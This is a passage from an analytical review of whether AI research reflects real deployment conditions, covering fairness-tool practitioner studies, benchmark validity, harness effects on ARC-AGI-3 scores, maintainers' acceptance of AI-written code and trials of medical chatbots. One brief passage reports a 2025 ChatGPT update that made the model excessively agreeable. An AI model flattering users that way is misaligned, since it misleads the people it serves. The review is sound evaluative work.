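A convincing verification study would examine the network a manufacturer intends to install, with its original layers and the software that turns its output into a decision. Before the work began, engineers would state the property in physical terms, such as a camera shift of several centimetres. The researchers would report every attempted proof, including those that ran out of time, and the amount of computing used. They would also repeat the work after the manufacturer retrained the network, since new weights need a new proof. A method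 that takes a month per proof might suit a part that changes every five years but not one that changes weekly.

Security research would need to base its assumptions about attackers on recorded access rules. A test could give an outside team the same number of queries, the same outputs and the same public data as a real outsider. It could also compare attacks on the model with easier ways of achieving the same goal. The defenders would report how many legitimate inputs their method blocked and how much delay it added at the system's normal load.

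Such tests would show that a method works under particular constraints. Showing that it works in a live system takes longer, because rare inputs and new attacks may not appear for months. If a certification authority for aircraft or cars accepted the method's results as part of the case for a product and then approved the product, that would be further evidence that is hard to dispute.

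## What practitioners report about fairness, documentation and audit tools

Companies also check AI systems with fairness toolkits, documentation templates and audit procedures. The constraints on these methods are mostly organisational: what staff know, how much time they have, which data they may use and whether anyone with authority will act on a finding.

Much of the evidence about these constraints comes from practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* brings together 161 studies of practitioners. Most of its authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft developed Fairlearn, one of the toolkits the paper discusses.

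### How the reviewers found and chose the studies

The reviewers already knew of 45 papers. To find more, they ran keyword searches in four computer science databases and several broader ones, including Web of Science and PubMed. The broader databases returned too many results to read, so they looked at the first 300 for each query and then searched the journals where relevant papers had appeared. They also followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new.

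The collection includes only peer-reviewed papers that report research with people who work on AI in industry. It excludes company case studies without research participants and papers that only describe building or testing a tool. One excluded paper describes how LinkedIn put AI fairness into practice. The collection therefore contains much of what people say about tools but omits some direct accounts of tools in live products.

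| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people as they work) | 3 | Not reported |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not reported |

Some studies combined methods. For example, 18 of the 26 workshop studies also included interviews.

A few of the review's descriptive figures cannot be right. It gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. It also reports that interview studies had between 12 and 55 participants, with a standard deviation of 25.79. If the average is 27, the standard deviation for that range cannot exceed about 20.5. These errors do not affect the reviewers' account of what practitioners said, but they make it hard to judge whom the studies represent.

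### Wider use of toolkits and guidelines

Fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 measure how differently a model treats groups of people and offer ways to reduce the differences. In studies from before 2022, many participants had never heard of such tools until researchers showed them one. Since 2023, participants have more often reported already using these tools and having adapted them to their work.

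Fairness testing also became more formal. Participants in early studies described finding bias by accident or starting informal checks after "water cooler conversations", while later studies describe specialists with established testing procedures. A 2020 study found that fairness checklists were rarely used in daily work, but in a 2024 study, data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items to suit their projects. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

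Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the apparent growth in tool use could come from who took part. Companies have created specialist posts in responsible AI, and studies that recruit the people in those posts will find more use of tools. One study in the collection avoids this problem, because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but a company can take ethics more seriously without using any particular tool.

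### Gaps in skills and time

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 mention weak organisational support. More than 100 describe tools or guidelines that are too general for the task. These counts measure how often researchers came across each problem, not what share of companies have it.

The skills gap is clearest in fairness testing. Several studies found that practitioners who wanted to use toolkits did not understand the difference between two common measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who deserve a favourable decision.

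Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. A model that approves exactly those 100 people satisfies equal opportunity, because it approves every applicant who would repay. Yet it approves women at only two-thirds the rate of men, which is low enough to fail a common test for disparate impact. The toolkit can calculate both results, but someone has to decide which one matters for these loans.

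The review summarises three studies in which practitioners lacked the skills that a tool required:

- Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists using interpretability tools, which are meant to show why a model gives a particular answer. The data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and explained away suspicious behaviour by the model.
- Deng and colleagues (2022) studied practitioners using fairness toolkits. Some tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring sex in the data. This can fail because other information, such as occupation, may still reveal a person's sex.
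- Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, and then used the measures they had picked to justify the model.

Each of these studies had at least one of the reviewers among its authors, so the review is not an independent check on them. More recent studies by other researchers report similar misunderstandings.

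Practitioners also lack time, which training would not solve. Responsible AI teams often have to work within deadlines and budgets set by product teams. In studies from 2024 and 2025, participants said this limited them to superficial bias checks when they could have done deeper ones. Deeper checks are even harder for start-ups, because they are trying to survive and seldom have a dedicated team.

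### Tools that do not fit the work

General guidelines often leave staff unsure what to do at a particular stage of a project. In 2024, Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. According to the review, their organisations struggled to apply the responsible AI guidelines published by major technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to specific stages of development. The sample is unusually large for this literature, but executives may know little about how their engineers use the guidelines.

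Toolkits mostly examine a model's predictions. Practitioners have asked for more help with earlier stages of development, such as exploring the data and choosing which features to use. They also need tools that suit their industry. In finance, for example, companies must follow fair lending rules and face limits on collecting and using demographic data.

Those limits can make a fairness toolkit ineffective even when experts use it. A lender with 20,000 applicants, half of them women, might approve 60% of men and 54% of women. If it knew every applicant's sex, it could measure the six-point gap to within about 1.4 percentage points. If it did not record sex and only 200 men and 200 women volunteered the information, the margin of error would be almost ten points. The lender could not then distinguish the gap from chance, and the volunteers might also differ from other applicants.

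Fairness toolkits were built for models that sort cases into categories, and practitioners have struggled to define a fair output for generative systems such as chatbots, which can give a wide range of answers to many people. Responsibility for these systems is also spread across companies, so a firm that wants to check its model for bias may need user data that another firm holds.

Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, and the reviewers call for more research in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Policies may also lag behind the use of AI. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, which is based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, a manager at a government ministry said that 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the relevant policies were still being written.

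Some researchers have designed tools around these constraints. Of the 161 papers, 19 proposed tools or procedures for a particular application, industry or stage of development. One team worked with ten practitioners to create Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms while prototyping a product that uses a language model. Another developed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists, who liked that it matched the requirements of the European Union's AI Act and fitted into their existing work.

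Researchers in this literature have described the organisational constraints on deployment in detail for years, so the complaint that research ignores these constraints is partly wrong. But researchers have less often built tools that satisfy the constraints, and have rarely measured whether those tools work.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are a good way to learn that a deadline left no time for an audit or that nobody knew who was responsible for documentation. When similar complaints recur across six years of studies, they are unlikely to be peculiar to one company.

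Interviews are much weaker evidence of whether a tool reduces harm. In a hypothetical example, two teams build hiring models. The first finds its fairness toolkit quick and pleasant to use, but the toolkit misses the model's bias because it treats the company's past hiring decisions, which were biased, as correct. The second complains that its documentation template takes two days to complete, but in completing it discovers that the training data leaves out people who have taken career breaks, and fixes this before release. The first tool would do better in interviews about ease of use, although only the second prevented any harm.

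People also cannot report mistakes they do not know they are making. The data scientists who trusted misleading charts would probably have said in an interview that the charts helped them. Kaur and colleagues discovered the problem by observing them at work, but only three papers in the collection used this method, called contextual inquiry.

A controlled experiment can go further by giving one group a tool, withholding it from a similar group and comparing the results. The review found only two such experiments. Depending on the outcome measured, an experiment might show that a tool helps people notice more problems without showing that they fix them or that users of the finished product benefit.

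The choice of participants also limits the evidence. Only nine of the studies included people in Asia, and many of those that reported participants' race and gender acknowledged having too many white men. Researchers also have trouble getting access to practitioners, so companies that refuse to discuss their methods are likely to be missing. Those companies' practices could be worse than the ones studied, or only more secret.

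### Fairness research and industrial settings

Studies that propose fairness tools offer different evidence because they show the conditions in which researchers tried the tools. Nepomuceno and Petrillo rated the work they reviewed on software fairness using a technology readiness scale from 1 to 9. A low rating can mean that a method has worked only in a laboratory, while the highest means that it has been proven in actual operation.

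The review placed 50 papers at levels 3 to 5, 26 at levels 6 and 7, and 11 at levels 8 and 9. That is 87 papers, although the review covers 95. A citation search added eight papers to an initial 87, so the ratings may leave those eight out. Even if all eight belonged at levels 8 and 9, that group would contain only 19 papers, or 20% of the total.

The papers also tested on a narrow range of data. Half (48) used Adult Census Income, a public dataset for predicting people's incomes. Another 37 used German Credit, which concerns lending, and 30 used COMPAS, which concerns defendants' risk of reoffending. All three include information such as sex or age that a company may not have, so a method can perform well on all of them and still be unusable by the lender in the earlier example.

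Only 11 of the 95 papers addressed what happens after release. Seven covered deployment and nine covered maintenance, with five covering both. The same review separately classifies 34 papers under "monitoring and model retraining", but most of these probably concern tests on a trained model rather than live systems, because 30 also appear under software testing and only 11 under deployment or maintenance.

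The review's selection rules may make the field look less practical than it is. Nepomuceno and Petrillo excluded short papers, as well as evaluations of existing fairness tools that made no original contribution, so a report on how a bank used Fairlearn would probably not qualify. Still, the review is better evidence than the interviews for the claim that research ignores deployment constraints, because it records what researchers did with their methods.

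### A third-party assurance framework in two organisations

Kim and colleagues tried to connect research on audit tools more closely with practice. They cite an earlier review which found that about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came with no evidence, even of a suggestive kind, that they were usable or effective. Their own framework had to meet five requirements:

1. It should examine both how people built a system and what the system does.
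2. It should cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, including the people it affects.
3. It should give assessors clear instructions.
4. It should lead to specific recommendations.
5. It should have evidence of usability and effectiveness.

An assessor using the framework first identifies the people who lead, design, develop, deploy and use the system, as well as those it affects. The assessor interviews them using prepared questions and collects the data, code, models and documents. The assessor then uses a scoring table to rate each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, a team gets the lowest rating for planning if it has not considered how people do the task without AI. In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades adapted from financial auditing, including one for cases where the assessor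 did not get enough access.

The first trial concerned the document-tagging tool at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it and learned that managers had pushed for the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and one participant described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and was never deployed.

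The second trial, at a public agency, covered a tool for allocating housing assistance. Seven people took part, including three who would use the tool. One of these users wanted to know how it affected people later in the process but could not find out. The same user struggled with some of the assessors' questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. So the framework itself faced a constraint on staff skills, although it was designed to include people without technical training.

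Both trials were retrospective. The firm had already decommissioned the tagging tool, and the housing tool was still in testing. The trials took place in real organisations, but they could not show whether the framework would catch problems in a system that people relied on every day.

Kim and colleagues also left out much of the intended procedure. They did not collect data, performance results or documentation for either system, so they tested the interviews but not the examination of outcomes. They did not interview anyone from the communities that the systems would affect. The first trial was not an independent test, because the researchers designed the scoring table using what they learned from its interviews and then applied it to the same tool. They also did not compare their method with others, and a few well-chosen questions might have revealed the same failures with less effort.

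Six outside experts also commented on the framework: three with experience at large financial companies, two lawyers at a car manufacturer and a director of a non-profit. The researchers found them through professional contacts and referrals. None had used the framework, but after a ten-minute presentation most thought that it was comprehensive and that experienced assessors could learn it easily. One repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three warned that assessors could make mistakes, for instance because their skills or judgement differed.

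(The accounting firm PwC sponsors the university centre that part-funded the research. Accounting firms could gain business if companies adopted this kind of assurance.)

Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say a proper test of effectiveness would randomly assign the framework to some projects while others continued with their usual methods. Researchers would help the first group carry out the recommendations, then follow both groups to see whose systems improved. Such a study would take years and need companies willing to open their systems to outsiders. One of the six experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to even a single third-party assessment.

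## Language-model evaluations compared with conditions of use

Researchers usually evaluate a language model on its own, but customers use it within a product that a company has built around it. The same model may answer questions from a bank's customers, write code for a games studio and give health advice to the public. How well its test results reflect deployment constraints depends on how much each product changes its performance.

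### From a model to a product

Suppose that an airline uses a language model to answer passengers' questions. (The airline and its figures are invented.)

| Part of the product | Typical benchmark | The airline |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions before every conversation) | None, or a short generic one | Two pages on tone, refunds and forbidden topics |
| Tools (other software the model can operate) | None, or a simulation | The live booking system |
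| Retrieved documents | The question contains everything needed | Policy pages that a search program finds, some out of date |
| Filters | Often none | Software that blocks certain questions and replies |
| Users | One complete, clearly written question | Passengers who leave out details or change the subject |
| Repeated use | Each question once or a few times | 50,000 conversations a day |
| Cost and delay | Whatever the researchers can afford | Two cents and three seconds per reply |

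Differences between evaluation and use can make a model's answers better or worse. A model that learned an old refund policy can answer correctly when given the current one, but an outdated page can cause a wrong answer from a model that would otherwise have been right. A model that gave a wrong answer in 0.5% of 50,000 daily conversations would mislead 250 passengers a day.

Errors also accumulate when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 82% of 20-step tasks if its errors are independent and it never recovers from one.

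### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, shows how much a single difference can matter. The games have no instructions, so a player must explore, work out the goal and plan moves. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, so it is not the share of games solved.

The model plays the game through a harness, software that sends the model each new screen, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's new flagship model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the earlier part of a conversation that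 has grown too long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,100 | about $19,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $49,800 | about $23,500 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort here, since the model scored higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

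An experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helps explain the gap. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

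The 62.7% figure is the better guide if a developer connects Astra to a product through a similarly basic interface. It is also the better figure for comparing Astra with other models that ARC Prize tested in the same way. The 99.9% figure is closer to what Astra can do in a product that uses OpenAI's memory features, which are available to any developer. A test that ignored these conditions of use made Astra look worse and more expensive than it would be in such a product.

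Neither figure measures how well Astra would serve the airline's passengers. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. The tests also leave out the airline's instructions, documents, filters and users.

Comparing scores across the two conditions is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the 99.9% as saturating the benchmark. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for GPT-6 Astra is 62.7%. Other models can also gain from a better harness. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

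A score can describe a configuration that nobody can buy. After the launch, OpenAI changed Sol's published score on ExploitBench, another benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that is not commercially available for Sol, and OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the old score.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

The same model can score differently under different harnesses, but a benchmark can mislead even when everyone uses the same harness. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality a test is meant to measure. Unlike a person's height, reasoning and harmlessness are constructs, because researchers can't observe them directly.

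GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems and is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. But a model may fail a problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic error, and it may succeed because the answer was in its training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes one check from the social sciences, which is whether scores on different tests of the same ability agree. Scores should also distinguish that ability from others.

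The broadest recent review of the subject is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They searched for language-model benchmarks in the titles and abstracts of 46,114 mostly recent papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. GPT-4o mini helped reduce the 2,189 results to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected and examined 445.

Fewer than 10% of these benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query in response to a request. About 41% used constructed tasks at least in part, such as questions about fictional conversations. Of the papers, 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

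These findings support the premise that much research ignores conditions of use, but the review has limits. Most papers had one main reviewer. When two reviewers independently examined 46 of the papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also excluded papers that dealt only with technical matters such as speed or energy use, so it cannot show whether researchers neglect those constraints. It omits benchmarks that company laboratories released without peer review.

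Construct validity does not guarantee that a test predicts performance in a product. A benchmark might measure medical knowledge perfectly and still be a poor predictor of how well a health chatbot performs if patients leave out the symptom that matters. To check whether a test predicts performance, researchers need to compare its results with people's actual decisions or outcomes.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

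Software suits this comparison because both test results and acceptance decisions leave clear records. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as a set of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. An AI agent tries to fix each bug, and automatic tests check the result. In practice, a project maintainer also has to decide whether to accept the change.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%.

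After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or broke the project's conventions, but some damaged other parts of the software or failed to fix the bug.

The maintainers did not have their usual automatic checks, and the agents could not revise their work after criticism, as a human developer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may differ for current models. METR suggests that better instructions could remove many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

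*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to live projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers accepted 84% of changes to documentation, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to improve performance. These rates are not directly comparable with SWE-bench scores, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask it to try again.

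Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes in which acceptance was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. It also cites older research on human contributors, which found that knowing a project's maintainers improved the chances of acceptance more than including tests did.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed code changes after projects had accepted them. The study covered 37,623 proposed changes from five commercial agents and a matched group of people. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. Results differed between agents, so this does not show that AI-written code generally lasts longer, but it does show that studying agents' code in use can reveal strengths as well as weaknesses.

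### Medical knowledge and medical help

Health advice depends more on the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home.

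When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions than people without an assigned model, and no better at choosing what to do.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants often left that condition out of their final answers. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message omitted necessary details. The models also responded inconsistently. When two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

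Existing tests would not have predicted these failures. Bean, Payne and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60%, and in several cases they scored above 80% where users' success rate was below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model, the results were also better than those of real people and correlated only weakly with them.

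Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from this experiment to divide the gap into parts:

| Condition | Relevant condition identified | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives a doctor's description | 95% | – |
| The model receives one message in a patient's words | 83% | −12 points |
| The model converses with the patient | 64% | −19 points |
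| The patient gives the final answer | 34% | −30 points |

Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could account for about half of the gap, and that measuring the rest requires studying what people do with the advice. Even the half that benchmarks could account for may be hard to measure without real users, because the calculation relied on messages that participants had written, and simulated patients had proved to be a poor substitute. They warn that the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

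The participants were not ill, and the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. The experiment tested the models under one constraint, the behaviour of ordinary users, but not in a live health service.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model built into their record system. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and measured how many had a treatment failure within 14 days. Three of the paper's 15 authors work for Penda Health, which runs the clinics.

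Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore did not demonstrate a benefit, though it could not rule out a modest one. The model cost about four US cents per patient, which was affordable for the setting.

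The trial would have looked more successful if it had measured only the quality of notes. Experts rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. They also examined 1,000 cases in which the model had issued a serious warning, and considered its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. But clinicians followed the advice completely in only 195 cases. The model's effect on care depended on whether busy staff acted on its advice, as well as on the quality of that advice.

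*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients after receiving a model's feedback, and were highly satisfied with it. But laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of the conditions tested, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials. User satisfaction was therefore a poor substitute for a medical result, much as a fairness tool's ease of use can be a poor substitute for its results.

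### What developers and outside groups test

Who carries out an evaluation also affects what it covers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, mostly from outside groups. The review covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

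Reviewers scored each subject from 0, for no evaluation reported, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. This gap exaggerates the difference in effort because developers' reports received a zero for each subject they omitted, whereas reviewers found outside studies by searching for each subject. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives rather than how good the evaluation was.

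Outside groups reported most fully on bias, harmful content and unequal performance, but they mostly studied popular models, especially American ones. Only developers could provide reliable information about the origins of training data, costs, infrastructure and the treatment of data workers, but they often did not. Only 8% of their release reports mentioned data and moderation labour. Reporting on environmental impact had also fallen sharply since 2023, although earlier reports had shown that it was possible.

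In interviews with ten representatives of model developers, one said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned reputational risk, a lack of staff and a lack of good methods. Some gaps would therefore remain even if developers were fully willing to publish.

The review excluded tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so it cannot show who does more of that testing. It also excluded models adapted to a particular use, so its evidence on both developers' and outsiders' tests concerns general models before anyone has built a product around them.

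Usage records could help fill this gap, but developers seldom publish research on how their products behave in use. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) reports that about 4% of company safety papers address post-deployment risks. It also quotes OpenAI, which admitted after a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable that it had not had specific deployment evaluations tracking such behaviour. Outsiders could also have tested the model for this behaviour, but only OpenAI could have checked how often it occurred across real conversations before and after the update.

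### The case for standard tests before release

Standard tests remain useful because researchers can repeat them. The Kenyan trial took almost three months to enrol its patients, and a new version of the model would need another trial. With a benchmark, researchers can compare the old and new versions under the same conditions within days. They can also compare different companies' models fairly, as shared test networks allow for verification programs.

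Field studies can also miss rare harms. If a health chatbot gave fatal advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, a trial with 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. Researchers can write hundreds of test questions that resemble the dangerous situation, but they still need usage data to estimate how often it arises.

Some risks also have to be checked before a model is released, such as whether it helps people make a biological weapon. Copying the intended product may be a mistake in these tests, because an attacker could add better tools or remove the filters. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games nearly tripled after two changes to its settings, so a test with a basic harness could seriously underestimate a dangerous skill too. But a claim that a model is useful to customers should be based on tests of the configuration they will use.

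Raman and colleagues propose combining the approaches in stages. Benchmark makers would state who wrote the questions, whether the model can ask for more information and who makes the final decision. A hospital could then see which of these conditions differ from its own, test those differences with small samples and run a trial only if the results were good enough. Testing with people can also begin before release. In the British experiment, real people consulted the chatbot about invented symptoms, so nobody's health depended on its advice.

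## Whether company authors make research more practical

The complaint's third premise is that researchers neglect deployment constraints because too few of them work for companies. If so, papers with company authors should address these constraints more often than similar papers without company authors. There is some reason to doubt this, because the certification papers that Tambon and colleagues reviewed mostly used simple public images even though industry was often involved. A better test is to compare papers in the same field with and without company authors.

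### Realism and scale in software engineering for AI

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues made this comparison in their 2021 survey. They classed 156 of their 248 papers as empirical and rated them on realism and scale. They counted a study as realistic if its participants, systems or data represented industry, and unrealistic if it relied on students or simulated data. About 60% of the studies were realistic. On scale, 37% used an application of industrial size, 44% used something from industry in a smaller setting (such as a company's data), and 19% used toy examples.

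Papers written entirely by company authors were only slightly more realistic than the rest. They differed more in scale. Company papers used industrial-size applications about twice as often as either mixed or academic papers, and academic papers used toy examples about three times as often as the other two groups.

The result for mixed papers matters most for the complaint, because collaboration is the proposed remedy. Mixed papers avoided toy examples about as often as company papers did, but they reached industrial size no more often than academic papers. Most used some industry data in a smaller setting. Companies may find it easier to share a dataset than to let researchers experiment on a full-size system.

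These comparisons involve few papers. The published percentages imply about 29 studies with toy examples across all three groups of authors. The type of study could also explain much of the difference in scale. About 35% of case studies used an application of realistic size, compared with 14% of benchmarks, so a group with a higher share of case studies would work at that size more often even if employers made no difference. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues did not adjust for study type.

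Scale is also only one deployment constraint, and a full-size test can still omit response time, cost and the skills of the staff who will run the system. The realism rating is even weaker evidence about constraints, because the reviewers extended it to accept AI algorithms and datasets as objects of study. A paper could therefore qualify by using real data without involving a product.

Papers with larger evaluations also discussed their weaknesses less. About 65% of the studies mentioned nothing that might undermine their conclusions, and this omission was more common in company and mixed papers than in academic ones.

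### Whether a company partner changes the content

Yamauchi and Katsurai tested whether SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, could recognise mixed papers from their abstracts. They trained it on papers from AAAI and IJCAI, of which 1,919 were mixed and 18,353 had no company authors, and set aside a tenth for the final test. If collaboration with companies consistently changed what researchers wrote about, the model should have learned to detect it.

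Fewer than one in ten of these papers were mixed, so a model could be right more than 90% of the time by labelling every paper non-mixed. Yamauchi and Katsurai therefore also ran the experiment with equal numbers of both kinds. SciBERT was then right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. On the original data, it barely did better than labelling every paper non-mixed, with an F1 score of 0.49 compared with 0.48. For each group, this score combines the share of papers the model found with the share of its labels that were correct, and the two results are then averaged.

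Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that mixed papers differ little in content from other papers, and that companies' practical needs may have little effect on that content. They also warn that the causes could be complex. But the model did slightly better than chance. If the balanced test contained about 190 papers of each kind, its margin of error would be around five percentage points, so the model probably did detect a small difference. That difference might concern subject matter rather than practicality, for example if companies favoured work on online shopping.

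This test could also miss a real difference in practicality. Two abstracts might both describe a faster detector of unfamiliar images, even if only one team had timed its detector on a car's chip. Errors in the affiliation data also make the groups look more alike, because a mixed paper with a missing company name is counted among the papers it should be compared with.

Academics led most of the mixed papers. Roughly 80% of the first authors since the early 2010s have been academics, and in AI the first author usually does most of the writing. The comparison also left out about 277 papers, presumably those written by companies alone. In the software engineering survey, company-only papers stood out for their scale. Both findings would make sense if companies work at a larger scale on their own projects but have little effect on projects that academics lead.

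### Topics at leading companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues compared what is studied at five leading companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a keyword search and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

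The companies published fewer papers but received more citations. Under fractional counting, they had 1,527 generative AI papers with 119,845 citations, or 78 per paper. The universities had 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, or 22 per paper. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each had more citations than any of the six universities.

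A few highly cited papers can change these totals considerably. Strauss and colleagues note that their data appear to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

Much of the companies' safety research concerned pre-release testing and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Company researchers gave low priority to policy and to risks that arise after deployment.

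Two language models also classified the papers on testing and evaluation by whether they dealt with issues after deployment. They put the share at only 15% to 35%, with little difference between company and university papers. If company authors made evaluation more practical, a difference should have appeared. However, both models left many papers unclassified, so this is weak evidence.

Strauss and colleagues' best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers fell within a list of high-risk areas. The table shows the fractional counts for each area. The rates per 1,000 papers, calculated from those counts, adjust for the universities' larger output.

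| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on behaviour, including persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Commercial uses, including advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
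| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

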